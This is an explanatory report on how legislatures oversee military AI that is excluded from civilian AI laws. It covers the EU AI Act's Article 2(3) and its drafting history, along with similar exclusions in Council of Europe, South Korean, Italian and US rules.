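# How legislatures oversee military AI that civilian AI laws leave out

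## Military AI and the powers a legislature has over it

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise require human perception or judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a drone video, ranking possible targets, steering a weapon or drafting a staff paper. Several governments now have general AI laws, but these tend to leave out the armed forces. The best-known of these national-security exclusions is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

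The law of armed conflict still binds armies when they use AI that civilian laws exclude, and some defence ministries have written their own rules on AI. But the risk assessments, regulators and fines that come with an AI law apply only to civilian systems, which leaves the legislature as the main outside check on military AI in a democracy. Legislative oversight covers everything a parliament does to learn about, question, limit or stop what the executive does. Parliaments developed these powers for ships, tanks and expeditions abroad, and it is unclear how well they work on software.

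### Three kinds of military AI

A decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or actions to a human, who decides. The American company Palantir builds the most prominent one, the Maven Smart System. It puts satellite images, drone video and other sensor data on a single map, marks objects that its models classify as military equipment, and helps staff match a target with a weapon. NATO bought a version in 2025. A person still decides on each strike, but there is disagreement about how much that person can check when the list of targets is long and time is short.

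An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy is an old and clear example. It is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. It searches for radar signals and dives on their source without an operator's approval. Many newer strike drones are harder to classify. Both sides in the war in Ukraine fly drones that use image recognition to stay on a target after jamming has cut the radio link. Many people would not call such a drone autonomous if a person picked the target beforehand, but new software could let the same drone pick targets itself.

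A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of work for many customers. Armed forces buy access to these models from frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable ones, for staff work and analysis such as summarising reports, translating, writing code and searching intelligence files. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini. A model used for this office work can also be part of a decision-support system, where it summarises the evidence for a proposed strike.

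### From statute to audit

A legislature can be involved with a military system at five points, and it matters at each whether members can stop a decision or only learn about it. Prior approval means that the executive needs the legislature's consent before it signs a contract, spends money or sends troops. After-the-fact scrutiny means inquiries, audits, reports and hearings once the decision is made.

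Legislation is, on paper, a legislature's strongest power over military AI. It can forbid a kind of weapon, require a human decision before an attack, or oblige the ministry to report. But parliaments legislate little in this area. Most NATO countries have no law dedicated to the defence industry, according to *Parliamentary Oversight of National Defence Industry* (Jasutis, Fuior and Tagarev, 2022), a study for DCAF, the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance. General procurement law usually governs what the ministry buys. Military intelligence has an even thinner legal basis. In most countries, its mandate rests on a few articles of the defence law, and the detail is in decrees and ministerial orders that the public often cannot read, according to *Parliamentary Oversight of Military Intelligence* (Jasutis, Fuior and Vashakmadze, 2020).

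Legislatures also have power over funding. The US Congress funds defence through two laws. An authorisation sets defence policy and permits programmes, and an appropriation provides the money. Most parliaments vote on an annual budget. Refusing money stops a programme and can also stop a military operation. In 1993, for example, Congress voted to cut off funds for US troops in Somalia. The difficulty is that members receive the whole budget at once. Jasutis and colleagues note in the industry study that budget debates give members a chance to discuss the defence industry, but members rarely use it because they have so much else to settle.

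Some parliaments also vote on individual contracts. The industry study lists the values above which a purchase needed parliamentary approval in 2022: EUR 5 million in North Macedonia, 25 million in Germany, 28 million in Poland, 50 million in Bulgaria and 300 million in Norway. Governments may have changed these thresholds since. In Hungary, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the ministry must inform the committee about large contracts and members can object, but the ministry can sign without the committee's consent.

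Consent to a deployment falls under war powers, the rules on who may decide to use armed force and what the legislature must be told or must approve. These rules differ widely between countries. A parliament that votes on sending troops can refuse, and its members can use the debate to ask about weapons and rules of engagement. But the vote concerns the soldiers and their mandate, so the software they bring comes up only if someone raises it. Deployments are also hard for a parliament to reverse once troops are in place, because withdrawal could endanger the mission.

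Hearings, inquiries and audits cannot stop anything by themselves. Committee recommendations do not bind the government, and at an ordinary hearing most committees can call only ministers and officials to account. In most European countries, a formal inquiry committee can summon anyone, including private companies, and those who refuse face penalties. This matters for AI because the people who know most about a model often work for its supplier. But inquiries are rare (the Dutch House of Representatives set up ten in three decades) and tend to come late. The Bundestag inquired into Euro Hawk, an unmanned reconnaissance aircraft, after the programme had ended at a cost of about USD 700 million.

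A legislature's inquiry can lead a government to stop a sale. When a Russian company wanted to buy Bergen Engines, which supplies the Norwegian and allied navies, a committee of the Norwegian parliament inquired into the sale, and the government blocked it under that pressure.

The blocking powers are also limited because they need a majority, and in a parliamentary system the majority usually supports the government proposing the plan. Minorities can get information more easily than they can block a plan. Under the German constitution, for example, a quarter of the defence committee's members can force an inquiry but cannot stop a purchase.

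### Why AI fits these powers badly

AI systems tend to have four features that make these powers harder to use. Older equipment has some of them too, since fighter aircraft also get new software and militaries kept secrets long before AI.

Military AI software changes after a legislature approves it. A committee that approves a tank knows roughly what the army will have in ten years, but approval of a target-recognition system covers only one version. The supplier will retrain the model, add to the kinds of object it can recognise, and adjust how high its confidence score must be before it marks something. An update may turn a system that finds vehicles into one that ranks them for attack. Whether a new vote is needed depends on price, so an update at no extra charge does not trigger one.

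The obvious remedy is for legislatures to review military AI periodically. In May 2026 the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the worldwide association of national parliaments, held a webinar on overseeing AI. *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026), the record of that webinar, lists continuous scrutiny first among its principles. However, the webinar dealt with civilian AI, and new parliamentary work on AI has so far concentrated on civilian uses. Ireland's parliament has a committee whose remit covers AI in every government department, but it has organised its work around democracy, education, justice, public services and deepfakes, not defence.

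Legislatures tend to grant money by purpose, such as air defence or training, and a licence for a general-purpose model does not fit these categories. A ministry can buy a model for office work and later open it to intelligence analysts, or connect it to a targeting system, without making a new purchase that a committee could approve. The limits on use then come partly from the contract and the supplier's usage policy, which sets the conditions on which customers may use the model. The military may ask for an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use the model for every purpose the law permits, whatever the usage policy says. The ministry and the company normally negotiate such terms without the legislature.

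Budget papers list weapons by name and number, so a member can ask why the army needs forty of something. Money for military AI goes largely to subscriptions, cloud computing, engineers who connect one system to another, and people who label images for training, and this spending easily gets lost in general lines for IT or support. Contract thresholds also apply to it unevenly. A five-year subscription at EUR 8 million a year, signed as one EUR 40 million contract, would need a vote in Germany but not in Bulgaria or Norway. If the rules let the ministry place five yearly orders instead, each would fall below the German threshold too. A framework agreement fixes terms and a ceiling for later orders without committing the buyer to all of them, so members vote on the ceiling without knowing how much of it the ministry will use.

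Members often need facts that are secret, such as how often a system mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, in what conditions the army tested it, and what share of its proposals commanders accept. Armed forces classify such information with some reason, because an enemy could exploit it. Suppliers treat the training data and the workings of the model as trade secrets. Under the third-party rule, an intelligence service needs an ally's permission before passing on information that came from that ally, and oversight committees often count as a third party. Members who have received a classified fact cannot raise it in public, and Jasutis and colleagues warn in the intelligence study that secret briefings can be a way to silence a parliament.

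### What parliaments reported about their own access

Comparative evidence on how much parliaments see comes from two questionnaires that DCAF and the NATO Parliamentary Assembly sent to the Assembly's national delegations. The Assembly is a forum for legislators from NATO countries and is separate from NATO.

The questionnaire on the defence industry, which ran from February to August 2021, covered committees' powers over the industry, their work on it, and what they can do when a supplier breaks the rules. Fourteen delegations replied in writing, at a time when NATO had 30 members, and the researchers added public sources and follow-up questions. In half of the responding countries, the defence committee had no specific power over the defence industry. Most committees discussed the industry once or twice a year or less, while the British ones discussed it monthly. Five delegations reported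 a committee visit related to the industry in the previous two years, and only those of Spain, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom reported a committee recommendation to the government. No delegation named a formal remedy against a company that delivered late or broke export rules. Oversight of arms exports was stronger, with nine of the fourteen parliaments receiving and debating regular reports on them.

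Jasutis and colleagues found that committees dealt with the defence industry more often where the armed forces relied more heavily on domestic suppliers. If that holds for software, a European parliament whose army rents American models and cloud services may examine them less closely than it examines locally built tanks. This is a plausible extrapolation, but it rests on data from only a few countries.

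The questionnaire on military intelligence, sent out in 2020, is relevant here because decision-support systems run largely on intelligence data. Jasutis and colleagues report that in 19 countries the responsible committees can obtain documents from the military intelligence services, although the scope varies. The usual exceptions are ongoing operations, sources and methods, and information from foreign partners. French law denies the oversight committee information on both ongoing operations and international cooperation. In most European countries, members get access to secrets because they are elected, with an oath of secrecy. In others, including Estonia, Hungary, Latvia and Lithuania, they first need a security clearance.

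Committees mostly learn about operations afterwards. The US Congress is an exception, since a few of its members hear of sensitive programmes in advance. Advance notice does not necessarily give them the power to stop a programme, and it may make the programme harder for them to criticise. In most of the countries, the standing defence committee does not supervise the military intelligence budget down to individual programmes, which is the level at which an AI tool would appear.

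Questionnaires like these are much more reliable on formal rules than on how well the powers work. A delegation knows whether a committee must approve a contract or whether members need a clearance, and a reader can check the answer in the statutes. But the respondents belong to the bodies under study and have reason to describe them favorably. The low figures are therefore more believable than the high ones, because a parliament gains nothing by reporting that its committee made no recommendation.

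Missing replies are a second problem. More than half of the alliance's members did not reply in 2021, and the parliaments that answered may well be the more active ones. SWP's *Role of National Parliaments in Defence Affairs* (2015), a German study based on questionnaires sent to Assembly representatives and embassies, lacked replies only from Luxembourg and Malta. The 2021 questionnaire also had no question about AI, and the replies came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before armed forces began to buy large language models in earnest.

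A legislature's role in overseeing a particular military AI system depends mostly on what it sees and what it can block. It may see the contract, the price, the terms of use, the test results or the record of use, or only one line in a budget. It may be able to block the programme, the money, the purchase or the deployment, or nothing. Access to information and the power to block do not always go together. One committee may vote on a drone contract without learning how the drone picks its target, while another questions ministers for months about a system it cannot refuse.

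## The EU AI Act and its military exclusion

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation 2024/1689, is mainly a product law. It puts duties on the company that supplies an AI system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). The duties grow with the risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight for a longer list of high-risk uses. Providers of general-purpose AI models have separate duties. Article 2 defines the Act's scope, and its third paragraph excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

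### What each part of Article 2(3) does

The paragraph has three subparagraphs, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces with the relevant recitals. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. They are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 24 covers the military exclusion.

The first subparagraph concerns the division of powers between the EU and its member states. The Act does not apply to areas outside EU law, and it does not "in any event" affect member states' powers over national security. This holds for any body that a state entrusts with a national security task, so the exclusion can also cover a private firm working for an intelligence service.

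The second subparagraph contains the main exclusion, which covers AI systems "where and in so far" someone markets, first supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The words "where and in so far" tie the exclusion to a use rather than a product, so the same software can be outside the Act when an army uses it and covered when the police use it.

The word "exclusively" matters most when an AI system is sold. A company that offers one face-recognition system to both the police and the intelligence services has a dual-use system, and under Recital 24 it must comply with the Act as the system's provider. An army or intelligence service that buys the system can still use it for its own purposes outside the Act. The Act also excludes an army's use of a product originally sold only to civilians, whether or not the product is modified.

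"Regardless of the type of entity" means that the exclusion depends on what the AI is used for, not who uses it. A contractor that runs targeting software for an army is exempt for that work, as the army would be. The Act still applies when an army uses AI for civilian work. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat Europol, the EU police agency, and Frontex, the EU border agency, as covered by the Act. These guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

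The third subparagraph exempts providers and deployers outside the EU when their system's output is used inside it only for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Act otherwise covers them if someone uses that output in the EU. Without the exemption, an American firm that analysed satellite images in Virginia and sent the results to a European army could have duties under the Act.

The second and third subparagraphs cover AI systems but do not mention AI models, whereas the research exemption a few lines further down names both. On a literal reading, a frontier lab keeps its duties for a general-purpose model that it sells in the EU, even if one of its customers is an army. The position is less clear for a model that a lab supplies only to armed forces. The lab could rely on the first subparagraph, but no court has decided the point.

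### From military purposes to national security

The clause in the Commission's proposal of April 2021 was much shorter and left out AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". A recital narrowed it further, to uses under the exclusive remit of the EU's common foreign and security policy. National security did not appear in the clause.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, widened the exclusion within months. Slovenia held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2021 and so drafted the compromise texts. Eighteen governments sent written comments on the first articles. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November, added national security to the exclusion clause. It also replaced the narrowing words in the recital with the argument that public international law is the better framework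 for AI in the use of lethal force. Defence was added to the clause under the next two presidencies, and the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022) lists national security, defence and military purposes together. The governments' ambassadors approved that text unanimously on 18 November 2022.

Leaked minutes suggest that France pressed hardest for the exclusion. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) drew on more than 100 internal documents from the negotiations. At the ambassadors' meeting of 18 November, the French representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position at a later meeting. A source on the European Parliament's side told the reporters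 that the fight over the exclusion had been one of the toughest and that Parliament had lost it. The minutes are good evidence of what governments wanted, but they do not show that France created the exclusion. The Council's text had already excluded national security for a year by then, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed the exemptions to the will of several member states.

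In 2022 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) proposed its own wording for the exclusion in *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, which seven other organisations endorsed, including European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and AlgorithmWatch. The groups accepted an exclusion for military operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy, but rejected a blanket exclusion for national security and wanted governments to justify each exemption as necessary and proportionate. Their main practical argument was that nobody can tell in advance that a technology will serve only national security. They pointed to Pegasus, phone spyware that its maker sold for security purposes and that governments also used in ordinary law enforcement. In EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), published during the final negotiations, ECNL warned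 of a "huge regulatory gap".

The groups lost on both points. Negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission settled the final wording in a last stage of talks that began on 6 December 2023 and ran for a day and a half. It keeps the word "exclusively" from the Commission's proposal and the wide list of purposes from the Council's.

### One model, three users

In 2026 the EU postponed the part of the Act that matters most to the example that follows. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025 and the duties of general-purpose model providers since August 2025. Transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, followed in August 2026, when authorities also began to enforce the rules already in place. A new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual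 sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Those for sensitive areas such as policing and border control were due in August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts, will start on 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the Council voted for the amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, on 29 June 2026. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines. None of the changes listed in the European Commission's overview of the Act concerns the military exclusion.

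Suppose a company sells a large language model in the EU, and an army, a military hospital and a border police force all use it. The company must document the model, follow the copyright rules and publish a summary of its training data. If the model is capable enough or widespread enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce that risk. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test the model and impose fines. The company's duties follow from selling the model on the European market, so they apply however the three customers use it.

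The army has a contractor connect the model to drone video and intelligence reports, and the software proposes targets to staff officers. The Act places no duties on the army or the contractor for this system, now or after December 2027, so it does not require them to keep logs, assess risks or give a human a real chance to reject a proposal. EU data-protection law might still apply to some of the data. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that data-protection law covers personal data first collected by private companies such as internet providers, even if a security service later uses them. She adds that the law does not cover systems that process data only on people outside the EU, which probably includes most targeting abroad.

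The hospital is the hardest of the three cases. The Act lists systems for sorting emergency patients as high-risk. A field hospital near a front line that uses one to rank wounded soldiers for surgery most likely has a military purpose, so the exclusion applies. Some military hospitals, including some in Germany, run emergency departments for the general public. When they use the same software there, the Act applies. A peacekeeping mission that treats local people is a less clear case. Recital 24 treats humanitarian purposes as civilian, which favours applying the Act. But ECNL asked in 2022 whether an army on a humanitarian mission acts for a military purpose, and the Commission's guidelines contain no example that settles the question.

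If the hospital does fall under the Act, then from December 2027 the provider of its triage system will be responsible for risk assessment, data quality, activity logs and documentation, and the hospital will be responsible for human oversight and monitoring the results. The provider may not be the company that made the model. Under Article 25, whoever changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. A hospital whose own staff set up a general chatbot to rank patients would become the provider, possibly without noticing.

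The Act covers border police. Its high-risk list includes migration, asylum and border control, and a tool that examines visa applications or flags travellers for questioning would normally count as high-risk. The police and their supplier will have the same kinds of duties as the hospital and its supplier, also from December 2027. Until then, the police's main duty is to avoid the banned practices, such as predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime.

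Even after 2027, protection at the border will be incomplete. *Automating Authority*, by the civil-liberties organisation Statewatch, points to an exemption until 2030 for the EU's large databases, and to a procedure that lets providers decide for themselves that a listed system is not high-risk. A government could also declare that its border screening serves national security. The Commission's guidelines try to limit this by treating the prevention of threats to public security as police work, which the Act covers. They also repeat the Court of Justice's definition of national security, which covers activities capable of seriously destabilising a country, such as terrorism.

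In practice, national security is hard to distinguish from public security. Vogiatzoglou notes that EU law defines both by reference to the fundamental interests of society. On her reading of the Court, a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while threats to public security are general and permanent. A company that builds a screening tool cannot know which kind of threat its customer will use it against.

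### When the police take over an army system

Suppose the army lends its targeting software to the police, who want it to pick out suspects in drone video of a demonstration. Under Recital 24, this brings the system into the Act, even if the loan is temporary. As the body using the system for the new purpose, the police must make sure it complies, and the Commission's guidelines require them to check this before they start. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, expect that such a system would usually count as high-risk and need a CE marking, the label by which a producer declares that a product meets EU rules. They doubt that anyone can guarantee this.

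Police may struggle to show that a system built for the army meets the Act's high-risk requirements. Many of these requirements concern how the provider built the system, including where the training data came from and what the developers assumed and tested. The police did not build it, and the army may have classified this information. Raluca Besliu interviewed several experts for *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026). Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi argues there that a check at the moment of transfer comes too late for a regulator to examine how developers collected the data and trained the models. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX adds that military developers may have used classified data, or data gathered without consent, which the civilian rules would not accept. To comply with the Act, a police force might have to retrain the system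 or give it up.

Because of the postponement, the police need not meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027, so a system could move from the army to the police before then with no risk assessment under the Act.

It is unclear how often such transfers will happen. Companies such as Hensoldt in Germany and Indra in Spain have an incentive to make them, since they sell to both military and civilian customers. Hensoldt told Besliu that its mission computers and military sensors had not gone into civilian use. The EU cannot easily check this, because no EU body tracks systems paid for by its defence fund after the projects end. Vogiatzoglou is less worried about the exclusion itself. A supplier with both police and intelligence customers must comply with the Act or build two versions, and she thinks a separate version for national security may not be profitable. That argument is weaker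 for military suppliers, because rising defence budgets let more companies survive on military orders alone.

### Was the exclusion legally necessary?

Recital 24 gives two legal grounds for the exclusion. The first is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The second, which applies to military and defence uses, is that public international law governs the defence policies of the member states and the EU. The recital treats that law as the "more appropriate" framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

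On the first ground, the critics rely on two judgments that the Court of Justice gave on 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned a British law that required telecoms companies to hand bulk communications data to the intelligence services. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules that made such companies retain data on their customers. Governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply because these measures protected national security. The Court held that a national-security purpose does not by itself free a state from EU law. It found that EU privacy rules cover what a state makes private companies do, though what the state does entirely by itself can fall outside them.

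Article 2(3) removes that distinction because it applies regardless of the type of entity. Vogiatzoglou concludes that the clause arguably contradicts the Court's reading of the treaties, which ranks above the AI Act. She also traces the wording to the governments' response to the Court. In 2021 they put an almost identical exclusion into a draft regulation on electronic privacy, and they then carried it over to the AI Act. A legal adviser to the conservative group in the European Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that the clause violated fundamental rights and every constitution.

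That is probably too strong. The Court decided whether existing EU privacy law covered certain national measures. It did not decide that the EU must regulate national security whenever it passes a new law, and a legislature may leave a field out of a statute. The judgments are stronger evidence against the claim that the exclusion was legally unavoidable. Constantino and van der Linden conclude more narrowly that the treaty did not require the exemption. If they are right, governments chose the exclusion and could narrow it. The judgments also dealt with telephone and internet data, so they are much weaker support for applying the Act to an army in combat than to a company that supplies an intelligence service. No one has yet challenged Article 2(3) in court, so these arguments are untested.

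In another reply to the treaty argument, ECNL says that the AI Act sets minimum standards for products on the European market, and that requiring software to be accurate and secure does not determine how a government defends itself. A 2009 EU directive set a precedent by regulating how ministries award defence contracts. A defence ministry would probably answer that the Act does more than set product standards, because it would let outside authorities inspect a targeting system and order changes to it, and few governments would accept that during a war.

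The second ground, international humanitarian law, is stronger on substance. The Geneva Conventions and their protocols contain rules made for combat. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and the AI Act covers neither duty. But humanitarian law does not require anyone to document training data, keep logs or report malfunctions, and an investigator would need those records after a mistaken strike. Constantino and van der Linden also stress that states rarely enforce it, and often only years after the event. The EU could have left combat decisions to humanitarian law and still applied some of the Act's record-keeping duties to military AI.

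### The rules that bind armies anyway

Defenders of the exclusion reply that military AI is already subject to substantial regulation. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that defence systems already face procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Humanitarian law also applies, since Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. These points are correct, and for a missile or an aircraft such rules can be more demanding than the AI Act. The table shows who applies each of them and what role a parliament has.

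| Rule | Who applies it | Parliament's part |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement rules | The ministry's purchasing office | A vote on large contracts in some countries, such as Germany |
| Certification, such as airworthiness | Technical authorities, often military | Normally none |
| Shared European standards | National authorities that choose to adopt them | Normally none |
| Operational rules, such as rules of engagement | The ministry and commanders | Questions, or a debate if a deployment needs consent |
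| Weapons review | The state, usually through ministry lawyers | No right under Article 36 to see the result |

Only the first row regularly gives members something they can refuse, and none of the five gives a parliament the right to see how well a system performs. Weapons reviews look most relevant to AI, but a ministry may argue that software which only proposes targets is not a weapon and needs no review. Reviews and certificates are also one-off checks, and in response to Gambula, Slijper objected that military AI would need continuous monitoring.

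Without the military exclusion, the AI Act would have produced documents, logs and incident reports outside the chain of command, and members of parliament could have asked a regulator about them. With the exclusion, they have to ask the ministry that runs the system. The Act would not have given parliaments a vote, though, because regulators enforce it.

A national parliament can fill part of this gap, because Article 2(3) does not stop a country from regulating its own services. The Dutch law of 2017 on the intelligence and security services, for example, sets requirements for the quality of data and the trustworthiness of algorithms. Constantino and van der Linden think these may come close to the AI Act's own rules on accuracy and human oversight. However, the Dutch law covers intelligence work, not an army's use of a targeting system in combat. Constantino and van der Linden also worry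 that governments have little reason to propose such a law in countries whose services have a record of questionable practices.

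## Similar exclusions in other AI laws

Other AI laws leave out the armed forces as well, and some leave out more than Article 2(3) of the EU Act does. They also differ in who decides that a system is excluded, and in whether the government keeps any duty regarding excluded systems.

### The Council of Europe's two rules

The Council of Europe, a 46-member organization separate from the EU and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also covers private companies acting on a government's behalf, so without an exclusion it would apply to a contractor that runs targeting software for an army.

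The treaty treats national security and national defence differently. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required" to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. This exemption comes with the understanding that the activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions and processes. Under Article 3(4), matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the treaty, with no conditions attached.

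Both rules are wider than the EU's because neither contains the word "exclusively". A system that serves both defence and another purpose can still be a matter "relating to" defence. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security rule a blanket exemption, citing the treaty's Explanatory Report, under which the rule applies whatever type of entity carries out the activity.

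The condition on national security creates no new duty, since states must already comply with international law, but that law is strict in Europe. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper by the non-governmental organisations that take part in the Council of Europe's work, calls the European Convention on Human Rights the centrepiece of the member states' human rights system. The European Convention has no national security exclusion. A state may limit privacy for national security only if the limit is lawful and necessary, so a citizen can challenge AI surveillance by an intelligence service at the European Court of Human Rights even where the AI treaty does not apply.

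The treaty's reference to democratic institutions may help parliaments a little. A member could cite it if a minister refuses to explain how an intelligence service uses AI, but the treaty has no procedure for such a complaint. Governments report to a conference of the treaty's parties, not to their own parliaments, on how they apply it.

Some activities could fall under either rule, because the treaty defines neither term. A government that wanted no conditions could classify its army's interception unit as defence. Joining the treaty would change little inside the EU. The proposal for the EU to join, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), would have the EU implement the treaty exclusively through its own legislation, chiefly the AI Act with its military exclusion.

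### South Korea: a purpose that the government defines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 4 excludes AI used solely for national defence or national security, and a presidential decree specifies which AI qualifies. The word "solely" makes the exclusion about as narrow as the EU's, but the government writes the decree and so largely decides how far the exclusion reaches. It can also amend the decree without a vote in the National Assembly. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reports that it did this in July 2026 for other parts of the act, such as public procurement and support for start-ups. The responsible Assembly committee receives new decrees and can object to them, but a decree describes a category of AI, not the individual systems in it.

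A Korean report from APC (2025), an international network of digital-rights groups, lists the exemption among the act's most disputed points, along with the lack of any banned practices and the weak penalties.

Even without the exclusion, few weapons would have counted as "high-impact" AI, the category with stricter duties under the act. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, lists the areas in this category. They include energy, medical devices, transport, hiring, loans and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations, but not defence, although a decree can add areas. The act therefore affects the police more than the army. A company that sells the same chatbot to the public and to the army still has duties under the act for that product.

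### Italy: a list of users

Italy passed an AI law in September 2025 to supplement the EU Act. Article 6, printed in the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), exempts certain bodies for stated purposes: the intelligence services acting for national security, the national cybersecurity agency, the armed forces acting for national defence, and the police when they pursue certain crimes for reasons of national security.

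A private company that builds targeting software for the army is not on this list. This hardly matters in practice because, under Article 3(5), the Italian law adds no duties for AI systems beyond those in the EU Act, which exempts such work.

Italy's law keeps more duties for the bodies it excludes than South Korea's does. Those bodies must still respect constitutional rights and freedoms, as Orrick's *Italy’s Comprehensive New AI Law* (2025) also notes. They may not use AI in ways that undermine democratic institutions or the freedom of public debate. Article 6 also requires developers to follow the law's principles on the reliability, security, quality and transparency of data and processes.

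A separate regulation is to set out how these principles apply to the intelligence services and to companies working solely for national security. The prime minister issues it under a 2007 law on the intelligence services, which requires an opinion from the parliamentary committee that oversees them. The committee therefore advises on the rules, but not on any particular system. The AI law orders no such regulation for the armed forces, so they have constitutional duties but no detailed rules on AI.

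### The United States: a type of system

The United States has no general federal AI law, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, writes rules for federal agencies that use AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI and to stop using a system if they cannot reduce its risks properly. It does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system.

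Federal information-security law defines a national security system as one that handles classified information, is critical to a military or intelligence mission, or involves intelligence work, cryptology, the command of military forces or a weapon. Routine administrative systems, such as payroll and logistics, do not qualify merely because the military depends on them. The Maven Smart System clearly meets the definition, but a chatbot that Pentagon staff use for unclassified letters may not, in which case the civilian rules would apply to it. Each agency applies the definition to the systems it runs, so the Pentagon decides which of its own systems the civilian rules cover.

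The exclusion also limits what Congress can see. In the Advancing American AI Act, Congress itself exempted the Pentagon from the requirement that civilian departments publish an AI strategy. Agencies also compile yearly inventories of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes AI in national security systems and all AI in the intelligence agencies, so a member of Congress cannot look up a targeting system in the inventories.

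Instead of setting its own rules, OMB refers to policies that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies wrote for themselves. The best known is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapon systems.

### The American rulebook for national-security AI

In October 2024 the Biden administration tried to fill this gap with a memorandum, NSM-25, that told national security agencies to adopt AI and protect it from adversaries (White House, 2024). A companion framework banned some uses, such as taking humans out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and required testing, human oversight and an inventory for a list of high-impact uses. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the memorandum to an executive order of October 2023, so both the memorandum and the framework rested on presidential authority.

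NSM-25 lasted about nineteen months. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls the old memorandum outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to produce a replacement policy for AI in national security systems, an update of Directive 3000.09 and a classified annex. The new policy must contain reporting requirements and follow the civilian OMB rules "to the extent appropriate". OMB's director writes it with the Committee on National Security Systems, an inter-agency body. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-established that committee under a chair from the National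 Security Council's staff. NSPM-11 itself orders no report to Congress.

Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum makes US policy on AI more cautious. The privacy organisation EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), sees the memorandum and an executive order of the same week as signs of a more cautious stance.

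The text supports both readings, because it loosens the limits on the government and tightens those on its suppliers. It drops the framework's list of banned uses, leaving a general ban on using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, along with a statement that commanders remain accountable. Companies must not be able to switch off, degrade or materially change a system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy. They can grant exceptions for up to a year, which they report to two White House advisers.

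One president easily cancelled another's rules, which matters more for legislative oversight. Congress had not enacted the framework, so it had no vote on ending it. Only a statute, such as the annual defence authorisation, would bind the next president.

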